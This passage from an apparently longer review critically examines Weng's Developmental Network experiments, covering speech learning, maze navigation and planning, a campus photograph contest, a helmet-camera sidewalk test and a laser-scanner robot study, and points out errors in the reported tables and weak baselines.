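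For each child, Raviv and colleagues trained a learning program that started with random weights and no knowledge of phonemes or words. One part sorted the sound into units of 20 milliseconds. Another learned to predict the next unit, and when it could reliably predict a sequence, the program stored that sequence in a dictionary. The units came to correspond to English phonemes, and the program acquired thousands of words. Its vocabulary grew at close to the pace of the child whose speech environment it was trained on, though three of its settings varied from child to child.

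Raviv and colleagues used cleaner input than what the children heard. They transcribed the recordings automatically and had a text-to-speech program read the transcripts aloud, which removed the background noise and echoes. The DN's input was more realistic in this respect, since its phonemes were real recordings from a room with some noise.

The study also bears on Weng and colleagues' argument that a network trained conventionally, by error backpropagation, cannot learn incrementally without going back over old data, because new learning disrupts old memories. The Princeton program is a deep-learning system, yet it learned day by day, in the order the speech occurred. At the end of each day it replayed some speech from earlier days, and Raviv and colleagues found that this replay was a key factor in matching the children's progress. So Weng is right that such a system benefits from revisiting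 old data, but a limited daily replay was enough for it to learn thousands of words. The DN saves storage by keeping no recordings to replay, but its phoneme experiments were too small to show whether it could retain that many words.

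## Finding the way in a maze and on a campus

In the language and speech experiments, the next word or sound did not depend on what the network had just done. An agent that moves around changes its own input, so Weng's objection to training on stored data is strongest for navigation. He has worked on navigation since the 1990s. According to Michigan State University's *Autonomous Navigation*, a learning system called SHOSLIF used a camera in that decade to steer a robot along hallways, including a straight section and a turn that it had not learned.

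In the doctoral dissertation *Optimality and Hierarchical Representation in Emergent Neural Turing Machines*, Zheng (2018) tested DN-2 in a simulated maze, on labeled photographs and on campus sidewalks. The patent application by Weng and colleagues also covers the maze and sidewalk tests and adds a planning test.

### Seven skills in a maze

The maze is a grid of up to nine by nine blocks, each 50 pixels wide. The agent moves forward one pixel at a time or turns by 10 degrees. It sees 75 pixels ahead across an arc of 210 degrees. In the dissertation, 43 lines of sight make up a small color image, while the patent application describes seven lines, each giving the distance to the nearest object and its type. The two documents report identical results for the tests they share, so it is unclear which kind of vision produced them. A simulated GPS also directs the agent left, right or forward,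 but it ignores obstacles.

The teacher is a program with handwritten rules, such as following the GPS when the way is clear, steering around an obstacle less than 20 pixels away, and waiting at a purple traffic light. It first teaches the agent to recognize objects in 1,000 images. It then teaches seven skills:

1. going forward when the next block is open
2. avoiding an obstacle and correcting the heading afterward
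3. turning left at a corner that has an obstacle
4. getting through a narrow path
5. turning right when the GPS indicates right
6. turning left when the GPS indicates left
7. turning left and then right to reach the destination

The program generates random mazes for each skill but keeps the blocks that matter to that skill. At every step, the teacher sets both the action and the name of the skill.

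The next task has two routes to the same destination. The teacher sets the name of the route but no longer the actions or skills, so the agent has to choose those itself. This is a better test than repeating a taught sentence, because nobody has demonstrated the whole route step by step.

### Choosing the cheaper route

In the planning experiment, the teacher also adds one to the route's cost whenever the agent enters a new block. When the agent arrives, the teacher makes it stop and "think". The agent receives a neutral background instead of its usual view, and the teacher links the route to its cost by taking the agent back through the skills it used, together with the final cost.

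The teacher then trains the agent to compare costs by presenting all 169 pairs of costs from 1 to 13, each with the verdict and the route to announce. In the final test, the agent starts with both routes active and keeps updating until its "speak" neuron fires more strongly than its "think" neuron. It then announces the winning route and follows it.

Suppose the two routes have costs of 9 and 6. The teacher has already shown the agent that exact pair with the answer, so the agent doesn't have to work out which number is smaller. It has also traveled both routes, so it doesn't have to devise one. Weng and colleagues stress that planning and acting share one network, with a taught switch between them instead of a separate planning module. The planning itself, though, consists of recalling two costs and a taught comparison.

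Fifteen agents took the route tests, and those that learned both routes went on to the planning test. The table shows how many of the 15 succeeded at each stage as the experimenters added noise to the GPS and the other sensors.

| Test | No noise | 5% noise | 10% noise | 20% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder route, combining skills | 15 | 15 | 10 | 2 |
| Harder route, "GPS blurring" | 15 | 15 | 6 | 0 |
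| Easier route, combining skills | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Easier route, "GPS blurring" | 15 | 15 | 14 | 13 |
| Planning | 15 | 15 | 10 | 0 |
| Actual sum | 75 | 75 | 55 | 30 |
| Printed total | 75 | 75 | 55 | 32 |

The printed total for 20% noise is wrong by two. The dissertation, which leaves out planning, has a larger error. At 10% noise, its rows add up to 45 successes out of 60, but the printed total is 55, which makes the success rate 91.67% instead of 75%.

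Zheng takes the perfect scores as confirmation that DN-2 learns a finite automaton without error. The scores also show that the agents could combine skills, at least on these two routes. Zheng attributes the failures on the harder route in the noisy runs to its having five subtasks, while the easier route has three, but the number of subtasks can't be the whole explanation. If every subtask were equally likely to fail, the 2 successes in 15 on the harder route would imply a success rate of about 67% per subtask. At that rate, only four or five agents would have completed the easier route, but all 15 did. Something on the harder route must be especially sensitive to noise.

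### Photographs from a contest

The second test used about 4,109 photographs from the AIML 2016 contest, taken around campus with a phone. Each came with the correct action, the GPS instruction, the most prominent landmark and the landmark's location. Zheng used 38-by-38-pixel grayscale versions and measured how often a network chose the wrong action.

The main comparison was with a convolutional neural network, the standard type of network for images at the time. It applies small learned filters across the picture and learns by backpropagation.

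| Network | Passes through the training data | Wrong actions |
|---|---|---|
| Best contest entry, a DN | 1 | 26.40% |
| Convolutional network | about 500 | 24.70% |
| DN-1 with more neurons | several | 22.80% |
| DN-2, 500 high-level neurons | 1 or 2 | 20.75% |
| DN-2, 1,500 high-level neurons | 1 or 2 | 20.01% |

The dissertation reports one pass through the training data for DN-2 in one place and two in another, perhaps because training had two stages. Either way, DN-2 made fewer errors than the convolutional network after a tiny fraction of the passes. This is an advantage for a device that has to learn while its owner is walking.

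The convolutional network used for comparison was weak, however. It had only two convolutional layers, while AlexNet, the 2012 network that Zheng says it was modeled on, has five. DN-2 also had preliminary training on what the landmarks were and where they stood, which DN-1 and the convolutional network did not have.

A comparison with a plain nearest-neighbor classifier would have been useful. Zheng tested DN-2 by four-fold cross-validation, training on three quarters of the images, testing on the rest and rotating the quarters. If images from the same walk ended up in both the training and test sets, many test images would have had a near-duplicate in the training set, and a nearest-neighbor classifier would have done well just by finding it.

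### Does Weng's objection to post-selection apply?

Weng has accused other researchers of training many networks and reporting only the luckiest. *Post-Selections in AI and How to Avoid Them* (Weng, 2021) explains the objection in detail. A team that tries k designs, each with n sets of random starting weights, trains kn networks, then reports only the lowest error rate. Suppose 20 networks all have a true error rate of 25%, and the team tests each on 400 different images. The measured rates will vary by chance, and the lowest will typically be about 21%. On new images, that network's error rate will go back to about 25%. Weng wants researchers to report the average and the spread as well as the best result.

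Weng defends the DN by arguing that all starting weights lead to an equivalent network, so there is no lucky network to select. The learning rule supports this, because a neuron copies the current input the first time it fires, which erases its random starting weights. The argument holds when each competition has a single winner, which is the setting Zheng used.

Zheng compared 48 network designs, combining four patch sizes for the low-level neurons, two numbers of neurons at each location, two types of high-level neuron, and three sizes of the high-level group. The lowest error rate among them was 20.01%. Weng calls luck in the choice of design "architecture luck" and expects it to be negligible in a DN, because the network adjusts its own learning rates and connections. If so, Zheng would have had little reason to use the photographs to choose settings for the campus system.

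The objection therefore applies to the 20.01%, but it does not overturn the result. With 4,109 independent images, the standard error of that rate is about 0.6 percentage points. If all 48 designs were equally good, chance would make the best one look about 1.4 points better than it was. This is much less than DN-2's lead of 4.7 points over the convolutional network, but about half of its lead over DN-1. The uncertainty is larger if many of the images resemble one another. In Zheng's favor, the dissertation includes a chart of the other designs, and Weng says that the convolutional network was itself the luckiest of several. Zheng also tested a chosen design in new places, as one should after a selection.

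The contest was closely linked to Weng's work. A call for participants preserved by The Mail Archive describes the DN as the "unified" solution to the problems of AI and neuroscience. The Brain-Mind Institute's fundraising page, *BMI-AIML Contest*, directs readers to the institute's website for details, and Weng founded and edits the *Brain-Mind Magazine*.

Weng says that the teams could use any learning program and that all of them chose the DN. He considers the contest an independent demonstration that one program can learn vision, hearing and language. It is some evidence that other people could get the program to work on all three. But because every team used the DN, the contest could not show whether it was better than the alternatives.

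### On the sidewalks

For the campus test, Zheng ran DN-2 on a phone connected to two cameras on a helmet. Google's directions service supplied the route. The network chose among six actions: forward, left, right, slightly left, slightly right and stop. The phone announced each action, and the person wearing the helmet carried it out. Zheng intended the system to help visually impaired people walk around campus.

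Training took four hours over three afternoons, from August 5 to 7, 2017. On the first day, the network grew low-level neurons from 3,051 samples. On the other two, it grew 500 high-level neurons from 2,432 samples while a teacher entered the right actions on a game controller. There were nearly five samples for every high-level neuron, so the network could not store each scene separately and had to learn what they had in common. Trimming unstable connections helped by favoring road edges over shadows.

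The campus experiment did not compare the Developmental Network with any other method. Zheng could have recorded the training walks, trained a convolutional network on them, and tested it on the same routes. This was possible because the teacher chose the actions during training, so the camera images did not depend on the network's predictions.

Zheng then froze the network and tested it on 18 route segments it had not learned, with similar paths, bushes and obstacles. Over 1,155 steps, its action differed from the user's intention 62 times (5.36%). Nine steps (0.78%) were unrecoverable errors, such as stopping permanently or bumping into an obstacle. Of all the experiments, this one gives the best evidence that a DN can handle places it has not been taught.

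"Forward" was the right action on 560 steps, or 48%, so a program that always answered "forward" would have been wrong about half the time. A program that repeated the previous step's right action would have been harder to beat. Zheng's notes on the segments list roughly 140 changes of action, so this program would have been wrong on at least about 12% of the steps. DN-2 made fewer than half as many errors as this second program, and it did not have the previous right answer to copy.

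Unrecoverable errors would seem more common to a user than the rate of 0.78% suggests. All nine occurred in four of the 18 segments, so more than a fifth of the segments had at least one. A blind pedestrian who got stuck or walked into something that often would probably stop using the system.

Zheng says that most errors came from untrained obstacles, such as bicycles and people on skateboards, and expects more training and a larger network to solve the problem. The notes on the segments don't support this for the nine unrecoverable errors, only two of which they link to an untrained obstacle. Three others occurred in a segment whose notes include an error at "overturn", which presumably means turning too far. The remaining four occurred in two segments whose notes list shadows and corrections of direction but no untrained obstacles. The network made no unrecoverable errors in five segments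 that did have untrained obstacles.

### Why the error rate was lower outdoors

DN-2 chose the wrong action for about 20% of the photographs but on only about 5% of the steps outdoors. Weng and colleagues attribute the lower outdoor error rate to the rules it had learned about how one action follows another. This is plausible, because the right action usually stayed the same for several steps and the network could use its previous action as a guide. Zheng could have checked this by showing the frozen network the outdoor images in random order and measuring how much the error rate rose.

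The scoring also differed, because any action other than the stored label was wrong with the photographs, while outdoors a person decided whether the action matched the user's intention. On a gentle bend, "forward" and "slightly left" may both be acceptable, and someone who has just heard "forward" may be inclined to agree. The outdoor cameras also supplied color images from two viewpoints, at 480 by 640 pixels, instead of one tiny gray picture.

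The person wearing the helmet probably made the task easier too. People keep their balance and turn smoothly without instructions, so the cameras would have kept filming the path from ordinary angles. A robot that carried out each command exactly could drift into positions that the training had not covered. The network's 5.36% error rate therefore applies to giving directions to a person, and could be quite different if the network were driving a robot.

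### A robot with a laser scanner

In *A Computational Developmental Model of Perceptual Learning for Mobile Robot*, a 2021 study from China, Wang, Yang and Xin used a modified DN to guide a wheeled robot past 12 fixed obstacles. Dongshu Wang, the first author, also led the 2018 speech study that extended the DN to words and phrases.

The robot sensed obstacles with a laser scanner. Weng and colleagues prefer cameras because a laser reading gives only the distance to a single point. The network's input was even further from raw sensor data, consisting of six numbers that described the angles and relative distances of the target and an obstacle. The network began with 152 examples, 19 for each of eight directions of movement. Reward and punishment signals drew the robot toward the target and away from obstacles.

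Between runs, the program reviewed the new situations it had met. It chose the best direction for each with a formula that favored ending up closer to the target, then stored the answer in neurons near those for similar situations. Over eight runs the robot needed 51, 48, 46, 43, 56, 46, 46 and 39 steps, and it hit an obstacle on the fifth. The start, target and obstacles stayed the same, so the runs show that the robot improved on one course but didn't test whether it could handle a new one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the environments were simple and that the robot collided occasionally.

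They also compared their modified DN in simulation with the original DN and with DQN, which learns by trial and error using a deep neural network. The modified DN reached the target in 32 steps, DQN in 42 and the original DN in 44. The original DN had 500 training examples, the modified DN had 150 and DQN had none. DQN needed 29 attempts to settle on a path, while the modified DN needed four. The original DN took the same path every time because it had no way to improve on its first choice.
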